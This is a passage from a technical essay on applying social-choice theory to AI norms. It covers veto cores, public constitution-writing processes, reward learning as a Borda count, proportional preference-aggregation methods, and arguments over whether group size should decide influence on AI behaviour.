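Twenty people and twenty statements were enough for the sampling method to give a result in or very near the core. Plurality voting did worse than a random choice on every topic. The voting rules ranked in the same order on data from real elections.

Schulze performs less badly than the theory suggests. The average violation of about one percentage point corresponds to one person in 100, which is small even on abortion. The case against the Habermas machine's rule therefore rests mostly on what could happen in an unusual group.

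Language models seem to do worse when the group is unusual. In a further test, all the simulated people were conservatives. On abortion, the statement the model wrote after reading 20 of the group's own statements scored 23 points, worse than the 17.5 for a random statement. Giving the model the people's profiles lowered this to about 11 points, but the sampling method scored 0.13. On healthcare, the model's statement did better than a random one. A plausible explanation is that the model drifts towards the views its training favours, which matters for any developer that plans to have a model summarise a consultation. All these people were simulated, though, and a model wrote both the statements and the rankings.

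### Whoever writes the drafts sets the value of a veto

In the case of the two statements, the people were evenly split and a lean of two percentage points in D decided the outcome. The same problem affects ordinary lists. Suppose the drafter of the 100 versions of the chemicals rule had filled places 1 to 80 with rewordings of one very permissive rule. The 60 who want strictness can still block only versions 1 to 59, and the core still consists of versions 60 and 61. Both are now very permissive, although nobody's opinion has changed and every group has kept its share of the veto.

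The Schulze method is immune to this kind of padding if the copies are exact, because adding copies of a statement doesn't affect how the others compare. The developers of the Habermas machine chose it for that reason. Chooi and colleagues reply that the number of similar drafts can carry useful information. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insulting one and is indifferent among the rest. The Schulze method then picks the insulting summary. Under the veto core, a minority of 5 per cent can block it, because they all prefer the other 99 per cent of the drafts. They add that drafts that are merely similar can still change the winner under Schulze, so immunity to exact copies is a fragile protection.

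Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on where the drafts come from. A rare draft is probably a fringe one if a neutral process produced the drafts, but if an interested party did, how common a draft is mostly reflects that party's effort.

Weighting all possible options equally does not solve the problem. Suppose the options are the numbers between 0 and 1, 99 people like only 0, and one person likes only 1. Any single number then has zero weight, so a rule could discard both 0 and 1, the only options anyone wants. Chooi and colleagues suggest weighting each option by people's average utility for it, after scaling each person's utilities to add up to 1. Blocking an option that many people value then takes a larger group. But this requires knowing people's utilities, which using rankings was supposed to avoid.

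They also consider using a model that has not yet gone through the later stages of training, since such models seem more politically moderate. In their experiments they instead drew a person at random and had the model write from that person's point of view, which gives everyone an equal share of the drafts. This is probably the easiest choice to defend in public, but it can favour majorities. If 60 people out of 100 contribute versions of the same rule, those versions make up 60 per cent of the drafts. To block the rule, the other 40 people would have to prefer more than 60 per cent of the drafts to it, which is impossible because only 40 per cent propose anything else. The 60 can block every other rule. The minority has real influence only if the majority's drafts differ from one another, or if some people contribute compromises.

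A developer could at least publish the distribution and check whether the winner stays in the core under several reasonable alternatives. Sometimes no statement will pass this check, as when two statements split the population evenly. It would then be more honest to admit that the choice of drafts decided the outcome. Under any distribution, 10 per cent of people can block only about 10 per cent of what is on offer, even if more than that threatens their basic interests.

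### When the core picks something nobody approves

Because rankings don't show which options people find acceptable, the veto core can go badly wrong. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* gives a small example:

| Person | Ranking | Approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, A, D | B and C |
| 2 | B, D, A, C | B and D |
| 3 | C, D, A, B | C and D |

Each person alone can block their last choice, which removes D, C and B. This leaves only A in the core, even though nobody approves it and two of the three people approve each of the other options. Adding more people and options can make the example more extreme. With 100 people and 101 options, the core can consist of one option that nobody approves, while 99 people approve each of the others.

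The paper's remedy uses only approvals. If more than a fraction 1 − s of the people each approve at least a fraction s of the options, the winner must be an option that at least one of them approves. In the example everyone approves half the options, so the winner cannot be A. A single scoring rule, which gives more weight to the ballots of people who approve many options, meets this requirement for every s.

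Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, add approvals to the rankings. They study *collective consent*, the question of which options a society should permit. It can permit all, some or none of them, and somebody else later chooses among the permitted ones. This suits a developer that wants to rule out unacceptable versions of a norm before its staff pick one.

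The *disapproval veto core* changes one thing in Moulin's definition: people cannot join in blocking an option they approve of. This stops a group from vetoing options its members find acceptable just because they prefer others. But it doesn't solve the problem in the example. Each person disapproves of their last choice and can still block it, and A still passes.

The *approval-weighted veto core* goes further by measuring a group against the people who approve the option, not against the whole population. If s people approve option a, a group T that disapproves of it can block it when

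|T|/s > 1 − μ(B),

where μ(B) is the share of all options that everyone in T prefers to a. An option without any approval fails automatically. Suppose 70 people approve an option and the other 30 do not. The 30 now count as 30/70, or 43 per cent, so they need to agree on more than 57 per cent of the options instead of 70. If fewer than half of the people approve an option, those who disapprove can block it without agreeing on anything better.

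Simply doubling everyone's veto would also stop options without majority approval, but it would give small groups much more power. The table shows the share of options that a group can be sure of blocking, whatever everyone else reports:

| Group, out of 100 | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted version | Doubled vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 30 | 30% | 43% | 60% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% | 80% |

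In the example with 101 options, the approval-weighted version removes the option that nobody approves. But it also removes the other hundred, because the one person who disapproves of each can block it. Society then consents to nothing, although 99 per cent of people accept each of those hundred options. Dong and colleagues concede that permitting them could be reasonable if a weaker protection for minorities is enough. A review board that can decline to act may be able to tolerate an empty result, but such a result is less useful to a developer, whose model has to respond in some way, even if only by refusing.

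They compared their rules on five datasets. The last column counts the cases in which a plain majority threshold, which permits whatever half the people approve, let through an option that a minority could have blocked under the disapproval veto core:

| Dataset | Cases | Options in each case | Minority overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal, from OpenAI | 319 | Four AI answers to an ethical question | 50 |
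| Artificial electorates | 600 | Five candidates | 115 |
| Political surveys | 9 | Candidates in real elections | 0 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 100 possible recipients | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 100 policies for self-driving cars | 0 |

Both amended cores avoid such cases by definition, so the test mainly measures how often the majority threshold fails. In CoVal, the dataset closest to chatbot norms, it failed about one time in six.

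The disapproval veto core has the opposite fault. In 52 of the CoVal cases and in every political, kidney and Moral Machine case, it permitted an option that most people rejected. In the typical political survey, the least popular candidate it permitted had 4 per cent approval. The approval-weighted version never permitted an option that most people rejected, and it permitted about as many options as the majority threshold. On this evidence, it is the better filter for a developer. It still often permits options that some people reject even when everyone accepts another option, and Dong and colleagues add a further step to remove those.

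### Several binding norms at once

The veto also extends to a whole slate of clauses. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) gives the example of a university department that adopts ten binding guidelines for supervising doctoral students. Since everyone must follow all ten, the paper's version of the veto core limits how many of the clauses that a group dislikes can be in the slate together. Suppose two of five clauses will be chosen, and more than half of the people rank Y1 and Y2 above X1 and X2. The slate then cannot contain both X1 and X2.

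Such a slate always exists. An organiser can build one by running vote by veto, moving the winner from the list of clauses to the slate, and repeating until the slate is full. Checking whether a given slate meets the guarantee is coNP-complete, as it is for the core with approval ballots. Aziz and colleagues also show that the new guarantee mirrors proportional representation. If everyone's ranking is reversed, the clauses left off the slate represent people's dislikes proportionally.

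A developer might also rank norms by priority, to settle which one the model follows when two conflict. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, extend the veto to such rankings by making it weaker further down. With ten norms, 30 per cent of people who agree on which two are worst can keep both out of first place. They can keep only the worst one out of sixth or seventh place, and they can't keep any norm out of the eighth place or below.

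### Combining policies instead of texts

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applied the veto core directly to an AI system's behaviour before this work on statements. A *policy* here gives the probability of each action in each situation. Each person has a reward function that scores actions, and so ranks all possible policies. The paper represents each policy as a point that records how often the system takes each action in each situation. These points fill a solid shape, so the share of policies that a group prefers can be measured as a share of the shape's volume.

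In vote by veto, each of n people in turn removes the remaining policies they like least, cutting just under 1/n of the original volume. Some volume is always left, and the developer picks a policy from it. Multiplying someone's rewards by 100 or adding a constant doesn't change the cuts, because the order of policies stays the same. Nash welfare, by contrast, depends on the choice of zero point.

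The paper also proposes *quantile fairness*, which selects a policy whose lowest ranking by any person is as high as possible. There is always a policy that everyone ranks above at least 37 per cent of all policies, however many people there are. In simulated inspections of five warehouses, with one person concerned about each, this rule produced almost equal results (a Gini index of 0.02, where 0 is perfect equality). Maximising total reward gave 0.44. Alamdari and colleagues did not include the veto core in these tests.

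Near-duplicate actions still distort the outcome when vetoes are measured by volume. Suppose there is one situation with two possible actions, and one person wants A while another wants B. Each cuts away half the volume, which leaves a policy that takes each action half the time. If the developer instead lists nine variants of B as separate actions, most of the volume consists of policies that rarely take A. The same two preferences then lead to a policy that takes A about 7 per cent of the time.

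## What happens to group shares in consultations and in training

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited 1,002 US adults to write rules for a chatbot's constitution and vote on one another's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the process. The sample mirrored the population by age, gender, income and region, but everyone in it already knew something about generative AI. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and demands that changing the constitution could not meet, leaving 275 statements.

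Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, with 708 people in one and 386 in the other. (These counts seem to include some people whom the researchers later excluded.) Each statement's score, its *group-aware consensus*, was the product of the two groups' agreement rates:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group A) × P(agree with s | group B).

The researchers added statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. After they merged similar statements, the constitution had 75 clauses.

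### A veto for each opinion group

The score measures how acceptable a statement is to both groups, so the rule works more like a veto than a division of places. A statement could pass only if at least 72.3 per cent of each group agreed with it. About 107 people in the smaller group could therefore block a statement that everyone else supported, while in the larger group it took about 196 people to do so. If the same 107 people had been spread evenly across both groups, the score would have been 0.81 and the statement would have passed. Each person's power to block a statement depended on how the software drew the groups, and was greater in the smaller group.

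People who agree with one another but do not form an opinion group have no such protection. Suppose 100 people are choosing ten clauses, and the software sorts them into groups of 60 and 40. Ten members of the smaller group approve only one clause, the same one, and nobody else approves it. The other 90 people all approve the same ten other clauses. Each of those ten clauses scores 1 × 0.75 = 0.75, which is above the cut-off, and they fill the slate. The ten people make up a full quota and get nothing, so the rule fails even justified representation.

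The actual constitution probably did better than the rule guarantees. With 75 clauses, a quota was just over 13 people. Every clause had broad support in both groups, so the average participant probably approved of more than 50 of them. If 134 people all approved the same ten rejected statements, extended justified representation would entitle them to a slate on which at least one of them approves ten clauses. They almost certainly had that already, because of clauses that nearly everyone wanted. Nobody can check this exactly, because participants voted on only a fraction of the statements.

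The rule left out the questions on which the groups disagreed. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* gives two examples of rejected statements. One put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Because the constitution included neither, the model's behaviour on this question depended on the rest of its training. Leaving both out may be sensible for a first constitution, but people devised proportional rules for such disagreements.

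### From clauses to a trained model

Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on the company's own, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes, but it matched every political group two to three percentage points less closely on a test that compares a model's answers with Americans' survey responses. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to answer more often. They had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

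The training process also affected how much each clause mattered. The researchers used the same prompts for both models, although some of the public's clauses had little to do with those prompts. A clause about disability can have little effect if few training examples involve disability. In early attempts, harmlessness data dominated the training so much that the models replied to "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses. The researchers had to reduce the weight of that data, and the public had not voted on that decision.

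Huang and colleagues considered keeping all the statements but using some more often in training, for example in proportion to their group-aware consensus. The resulting mixture would not be proportional, because a statement that one group completely rejects would still have a weight of zero. A developer could instead sample each group's clauses in proportion to the group's size, but contradictory clauses would then train the model towards conflicting behaviour.

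### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged answers instead of writing rules. Each person reviewed between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

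An average agreement of 80 per cent with the Spec could mean that everyone agrees with it on four comparisons out of five, or that a fifth of the participants disagree with it every time. Only the second case involves a group with a claim to a share of the norms.

Researchers and a reasoning model then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreement. The automated search kept proposals that raised agreement with the participants' rankings. If 60 people want one thing and 40 want the opposite, this test favours the 60. OpenAI said it had focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. Its internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were less likely to accept changes to the rules highest in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had least influence over the norms that users cannot override.

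*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is a newer dataset of about 15,000 criteria from the same participants for judging answers to 986 prompts. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full dataset preserves conflicting views, while a shorter version keeps up to four criteria per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with one another.

Choosing criteria by average rating does not guarantee proportional representation. If 17 people rate the criteria for a prompt and four criteria are chosen, five people who share a criterion fill a quota. But if those five rate it 8 and the other twelve rate it −2, its average is 0.9, and it will probably lose. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included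 one criterion to provide relevant Islamic context and another to avoid religious commentary unless the user wanted it, but the short list contains neither.

On new answers, each version put about three quarters of the pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking. This suggests that the short version loses little information, but a comparison with the crowd's average would barely show a loss that affected only a minority.

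Company staff still did most of the writing in August 2026, as McMullan and Frazier (2026) noted in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*

### Why reward models follow the Borda count

Standard reward learning implicitly uses a form of the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's *Borda score* is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda scores if the developer knows what fraction of people prefer each answer to each other answer, and can give every answer any score.

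The proof is short. If the reward model predicts too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's score improves the fit, and if it predicts too many, lowering the score does. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates are therefore equal:

Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side increases with r(y), and every answer is compared with the same set of alternatives, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

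Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60 per cent of the time against either alternative, so its Borda score is 0.6. Answer B wins 40 per cent of the time against A and always against C, which averages to 0.7. The reward model therefore puts B first, although a majority prefers A. Reward learning can thus favour a compromise that nobody strongly dislikes.

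This protection is fragile. When several annotators compare the same answers, many developers record only the majority's choice. A then beats both B and C, and comes first. The result also depends on which answers the developer includes. If annotators see random pairs from a pool of candidate answers, B stays ahead only if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Adding enough near-copies of A and B would make A the winner, even if nobody changed their opinion.

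With only two answers, there is no compromise to favour. If 51 people prefer A and 49 prefer B, A gets a slightly higher reward, and a model that only maximises reward gives A every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this result is also unstable, because if two people switch from A to B, the model goes from always giving A to always giving B.

### Nash learning has the same problem

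*Nash learning from human feedback* treats training as a game between two policies and uses no reward scores. A policy is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, and it wins when people prefer its answer to the other policy's. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat on average.

If one answer beats every other by a majority, Nash learning always gives that answer, so it too picks A in the 51–49 case. It also picks A with the 60 and 40 people above, although everyone ranks B first or second. In that example, the minority gets a worse result from Nash learning than from standard reward learning.

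The method mixes answers only when majorities run in a circle, and even then the shares are not proportional. In the following example, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A:

| Ranking | People, out of 100 | How often the policy gives their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 50% |
| B, C, A | 35 | 20% |
| C, A, B | 25 | 30% |

The group of 35 gets its favourite answer less often than the group of 25, because the probabilities depend on the sizes of the majorities when answers are compared in pairs, not on how many people favour each answer.

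### Different populations with the same comparisons

A developer might try to correct this by working out the size of each group and giving it a matching share. But pooled comparisons do not contain enough information. Consider two populations choosing among three answers:

| Population | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Second | B, A, C | C, A, B |

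In both populations, people split 50–50 on every comparison between two answers. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. More data of the same kind would not help the developer tell the populations apart, because it would only make the developer more certain that every comparison is tied.

The same example shows a limit on what any method can guarantee. One of the three answers must get a probability of at most one third, and the data are consistent with half the population favouring that answer. That half would then get at most two thirds of its proportional share. With M answers, the limit is 2/M of the proportional share. With 100 answers, half the population might get its favourite no more than 1 per cent of the time.

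This problem comes from pooling anonymous choices between two answers. Rankings do not have it, since they show everyone's first choice. A developer could also ask annotators to pick the best of several answers, or keep track of who made which comparisons.

### Estimating the shares anyway

Kim and colleagues propose a method that uses only pooled comparisons and gets as close to proportional shares as the data allow. Let w_k be the fraction of people whose favourite is answer k, and π_k the probability that the model gives that answer. The method has to meet four conditions, or *axioms*:

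- *Monotonicity*: an answer cannot become less likely because people rank it higher.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the policy must favour it.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: π_k ≥ α · w_k for every answer, where α lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the population.
- *Population-bounded manipulability*: by reporting false rankings, the people who favour k can raise π_k to at most γ₁w_k + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

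Standard reward learning and Nash learning both fail the last two conditions, however small α and γ₁ are. Picking a person at random and following their favourite meets all four conditions with α = 1, but the developer would have to know people's favourites.

Kim and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit for each group. If 40 per cent of people prefer some other answer to this one, at most 60 per cent can have it as their favourite. The limit for answer i is therefore its worst result against any alternative:

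u_i = min over j of P(i preferred to j).

Staying within these limits is necessary but not sufficient for a set of shares to be feasible. The policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its limit, π_i = u_i/Σ u_j.

In an earlier example, 60 people ranked the number of warnings few, some, many, while 30 ranked it some, few, many, and 10 ranked it many, some, few. The method gives:

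| Answer | People who favour it | Upper limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few warnings | 60% | 0.6 | 54.5% |
| Some warnings | 30% | 0.4 | 36.4% |
| Many warnings | 10% | 0.1 | 9.1% |

The limits add up to 1.1, so every group gets at least 1/1.1, or 91 per cent, of its share. The developer can calculate this figure without knowing the true shares. With two answers, the limits add up to 1 and the shares are exactly proportional. In general, the limits of any two answers add up to at most 1, so the limits of M answers add up to at most M/2. The method therefore guarantees each group at least 2/M of its share, and the tied populations show that no method can guarantee more in every case.

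A group can gain a little by misreporting its preferences. If the 60 falsely ranked "many" above "some", they would raise the probability of their favourite from 54.5 to 60 per cent. The 10 could not get theirs above 10 per cent whatever they reported. The general limit on this probability is looser, at (1 + w_k)/2, which would be 55 per cent for a group of 10.

### Tests of the proportional policy

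Kim and colleagues first tried the method on 100,000 comparisons drawn from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model in three tests. One used artificial preferences among ten colours, and the other two used GPT-4.1 to compare answers that differed in expertise or style. The table gives the win rate, which is how often people would prefer the policy's choice to a random film or to the original model's answer. It also gives the lowest fraction of its proportional share that any group received. The standard method for the films is reward learning. For the language model tests, it is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

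| Test | Win rate, proportional policy | Lowest share, proportional policy | Win rate, standard method | Lowest share, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.9% | 49% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Colours | 61.6% | 9% | 85.7% | 0% |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 14% | 77.0% | 13% |
| Style | 84.0% | 50% | 84.8% | 38% |

On the films, Nash learning also left some group with nothing, and its win rate was 77.1 per cent. Proportionality appears to lower the win rate a lot there, but some loss is unavoidable when a policy gives minorities their share, because a win rate counts pleasing the majority as success. The tests of expertise and style are closer to a chatbot's work, and the benefits there were smaller. For expertise, the two methods hardly differ. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, which added noise to the measured shares.

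A developer can adjust the method to put more weight on answers with high limits. At the extreme, the method always picks an answer that beats each of the others in a majority vote, if there is one. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule that always picks such an answer can also guarantee every group some fraction of its share.

### Why first choices are not enough for the core

The method's guarantee covers only people's favourites, and Kim and colleagues leave lower-ranked preferences to future work. In the earlier example, groups of 60, 30 and 10 each value their own answer at 1, a compromise at 0.7 and everything else at 0. Everyone ranks the compromise second. The group of 60 ranks the answer of the 30 third, and the other two groups rank the answer of the 60 third.

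The upper limits are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the groups' own answers and 0.4 for the compromise. The compromise is nobody's first choice, but the comparisons cannot show this, and 40 per cent of people prefer it to the 60-person group's answer. The model therefore gives the compromise on 29 per cent of occasions, and the groups' utilities are about 0.63, 0.41 and 0.27. Everyone would have a utility of 0.7 if the model always gave the compromise, so all 100 people could block this mix of answers, and it is not in the core.

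### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach is to train several reward models that disagree with one another as often as people do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call a weighted set of reward models *pairwise calibrated* if, whenever 60 per cent of annotators prefer one answer to another, reward models with 60 per cent of the weight do too. They allow a small average error:

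average of (predicted fraction − actual fraction)² ≤ ε.

For the emoji example, two reward models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are enough. In general, the number of reward models needed grows in proportion to 1/ε and does not depend on the number of annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so the researchers use an approximate procedure. They train one reward model on the fractions of annotators who chose each answer, train the next on the remaining errors, and adjust the weights each time.

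The tests used four public datasets with several judgments per comparison. Human annotators made the judgments in three of the datasets, and software made them in the fourth. Sets of two to four reward models matched the votes better than any single reward model that always picks a winner could, and the improvement levelled off at about six models. The reward models also ranked new answers differently from one another, so they were not just copies. For many developers, the first obstacle would be the data, since datasets often record only the majority's choice.

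Matching the votes on pairs does not guarantee proportional influence, because the true population remains unknown. Suppose the real population is the second one in the earlier example, where half the people favour B and half favour C. Two reward models, one ranking the answers A, B, C and the other C, B, A, would be perfectly calibrated. If the developer trained one language model on each and used them equally often, A, which is nobody's favourite, would appear half the time, and B would never appear.

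Squared error also penalises a reward model very little for ignoring a small group. If 10 per cent of people disagree with everyone else on every comparison, a single reward model that ignores them has an error of only 0.1² = 0.01. The researchers' method for removing extreme reward models could make this worse. It classes a reward model as an *outlier* if it disagrees with the population much more often than the best possible reward model does. Here the majority's reward model disagrees with a random person 10 per cent of the time and the minority's 90 per cent of the time. If the limit were three times the minimum, the developer would discard the minority's model. A developer may want this if the minority asks for something dangerous, but the method would also discard the model of a harmless minority.

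### Choosing whose comparisons to use

A developer can also change who provides the comparisons. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed *sortition*, the lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. They started with PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,394 people from various countries rated chatbot answers and gave details about themselves. The lottery drew a panel of 145, using quotas to roughly match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. Of all the lotteries that met these quotas, they used the one that made the lowest chance of selection for any participant as high as possible.

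They fine-tuned Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters in several ways. The *hard panel* version used only the 5,737 comparisons from the 145 people. The *soft panel* version used all 57,750 comparisons but weighted people by their chance of selection. Other versions used either the full dataset without weights or a ready-made subset of 230 people meant to represent the United States.

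For the test, GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each of the 75 clauses in Anthropic's public constitution and ranked the models' answers. These are the results for the largest models:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first |
|---|---|
| Hard panel against full dataset | 61.8% |
| Hard panel against ready-made US subset | 57.6% |
| Soft panel against full dataset | 52.0% |

Both panels' advantages over the rival datasets grew with model size, but it is less clear that better representation explains them. The hard panel's training objective, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, is identical to the soft panel's. If representation were the main cause, the two should do about equally well, but the hard panel's lead over the full dataset was several times larger than the soft panel's. Sana and colleagues drew only one hard panel, and its members may have happened to suit the test.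 Training repeatedly on a smaller dataset may also have helped. They checked one other explanation, that the hard panel had changed the model more, and found the same order after training it for fewer steps. The soft panel's small lead could come from better representation or from giving people equal weight regardless of how many comparisons they had made. Only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the United States.

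Even a perfectly representative panel would not give groups proportional influence over the result. Sortition changes who votes, but DPO still combines the votes in much the same way. If 60 per cent of the population dislikes emojis, about 60 per cent of the panel will too, and a strongly optimised model will rarely use them. The test was unlikely to detect this, because the 75 clauses were chosen for broad support in both opinion groups.

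### How optimisation changes the shares

After the developer has combined people's views into a reward, training the language model can still change each group's share. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes what happens in the ideal case, when training fully achieves its objective. If π₀ is the starting model, the trained model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)),

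where β is higher when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. Suppose there are two answers and the starting model gives each half the time. The table shows how often the trained model gives the majority's answer:

| β | 51 people against 49 | 60 people against 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% |
| 100 | 98% | nearly 100% |

Every row uses the same reward model, which predicts people's choices perfectly, and only the strength of optimisation differs. At β = 1 the shares are exactly proportional, but that depends on the starting model, so a fair reward model does not ensure a fair language model. If 60 per cent of people dislike emojis and the starting model uses them in 90 per cent of its answers, the trained model at β = 1 still uses them in 86 per cent.

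Setting a proportional policy as the target avoids this problem only if training reaches the target. In the test with ten colours, Kim and colleagues' formula would guarantee every group at least 20 per cent of its share. In the fine-tuned model, the worst-off group got only 9 per cent of its share, less than half the guaranteed minimum, because of errors in the estimated preferences, the fine-tuning or both.

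Shares are safer if the developer applies them after optimisation. It can train a separate language model on each reward model and have software pick one of the language models at random for every request, according to the weights. The weights stay the same however strongly each model is optimised. The disadvantages are the cost of running several models and uncertainty about what the weights should be. Asking some annotators to choose their favourite of several answers would reduce that uncertainty, and would be a fairly small change to how developers collect feedback.

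## Whether influence over AI norms should follow group size

A developer could apply a proportional method correctly and still face the objection that influence should not follow group size at all. The case for proportional influence rests on four premises:

1. The norms of a widely used model are a collective decision, not just the company's own business.
2. The people whom the norms affect have equal claims to influence them.
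3. If individuals have equal claims, groups should have influence in proportion to their size.
4. An outcome is more legitimate if no group can object to it on these terms.

### Whose decision the norms are

Companies still write the norms for their AI models, so the claim that norms are a collective decision is false as a description of current practice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully incorporated the results of its public deliberations. A company can also defend this arrangement. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that companies have property rights in their models, reputations to protect and perhaps an interest in free speech. On this view, the company may decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, and outsiders have no standing to demand a say.

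One argument for giving people a say over AI norms is that some norms restrict people who never agreed to them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its user can switch to another assistant or walk to a shop, the assistant coerces nobody, just as a vegan supermarket coerces nobody. But if everyone has to shop through that assistant, its users lose a real freedom and the company owes them a justification. The company cannot prove that its norms are correct, because reasonable people disagree about ethics and even about whether ethical questions have correct answers. Giving everyone affected a say is meant to provide a political justification instead.

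On this account, the need for a public say depends partly on the market. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a choice of differently aligned assistants could prevent the coercion without a vote. But choice does not help people who are harmed by what other users do. Someone whose neighbour asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous chemical gains nothing from being free to use a different chatbot. The case for a collective decision is therefore strongest for norms that affect third parties and for models that people cannot easily avoid, and weakest for tone and style.

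### Evidence and authority

Even when a company should consult people, Coyne distinguishes three roles their answers can play. Annotators may *extend* the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to consider. They may provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have *authority*, so that their answers bind the developer because of whom they represent, whether or not the answers are correct.

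The role determines what a developer should do with a minority's answers. The first two columns of this table follow Coyne's recommendations:

| Question | Role of the annotators | What this implies for a minority's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mostly extension | The company may overrule them |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | They matter only if they are right |
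| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's views | They count in proportion, as in a poll |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | They have a claim to fair treatment |

Proportional influence does harm on factual questions. Suppose eleven people independently answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right about 92 per cent of the time, but a model that gives each answer as often as people chose it is right only 70 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum warn that real voters are rarely independent and not always competent, and that a panel of experts could also gain accuracy from majority voting. Neither point is a reason for a model to sometimes state the wrong dose of a drug. Peters, who proposed proportional rules for emojis,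 also expects that majority rules might in theory reduce a model's false statements more.

Many judgments mix fact and preference. An annotator who picks the more cautious of two medical answers may think it more accurate or may simply like caution, and Peters leaves open what proportionality should mean in such cases. Coyne proposes asking about each aspect separately and using a different training process for each. Pharmacologists could check the dose while a representative panel decides how many warnings to include. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each aspect counts in the finished model.

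Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority, and that a group has some only if it is random or representative and the company has agreed to be bound by its decisions. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, it tended to reject annotators who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. That makes sense if annotators are there to apply the company's judgment, but it removes the people a proportional rule would protect. A company that presents such a process as public decision-making also shifts some of the blame for its model's failures onto people who never controlled the model.

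### From equal people to proportional groups

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) describes alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. According to *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, political theorists widely regard equal weight for each person's opinion as the defining feature of democracy. But equal weight does not by itself make influence proportional. In the example with groups of 60, 30 and 10, majority rule gives each person one vote, yet the group of 60 would win all ten places.

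Van der Hout and McGann (2009), in *Proportional Representation Within the Limits of Liberalism Alone*, argue that proportional elections follow from treating individual voters equally, without appeal to fairness between parties or social groups. Critics dispute the proof. Even if it succeeds, it concerns who sits in a parliament. Parliaments usually pass laws by majority, so a party with 10 per cent of the seats does not write 10 per cent of the laws. The comparison with elections therefore supports a representative panel of stakeholders more clearly than it supports a constitution with a clause for each group.

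Repeated decisions provide a better argument for proportional influence. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. If the same 60 of 100 people win every vote, the other 40 have equal votes but no influence. Dividing ten clauses, or a thousand conversations, in proportion to group size gives their votes some effect. This argument does not require groups to have rights of their own, because each person brings the same share of influence to any group they join. It is weak for a single yes-or-no norm. It is also weak where the majority changes from topic to topic, because majority rule may already give most people a reasonable share of wins.

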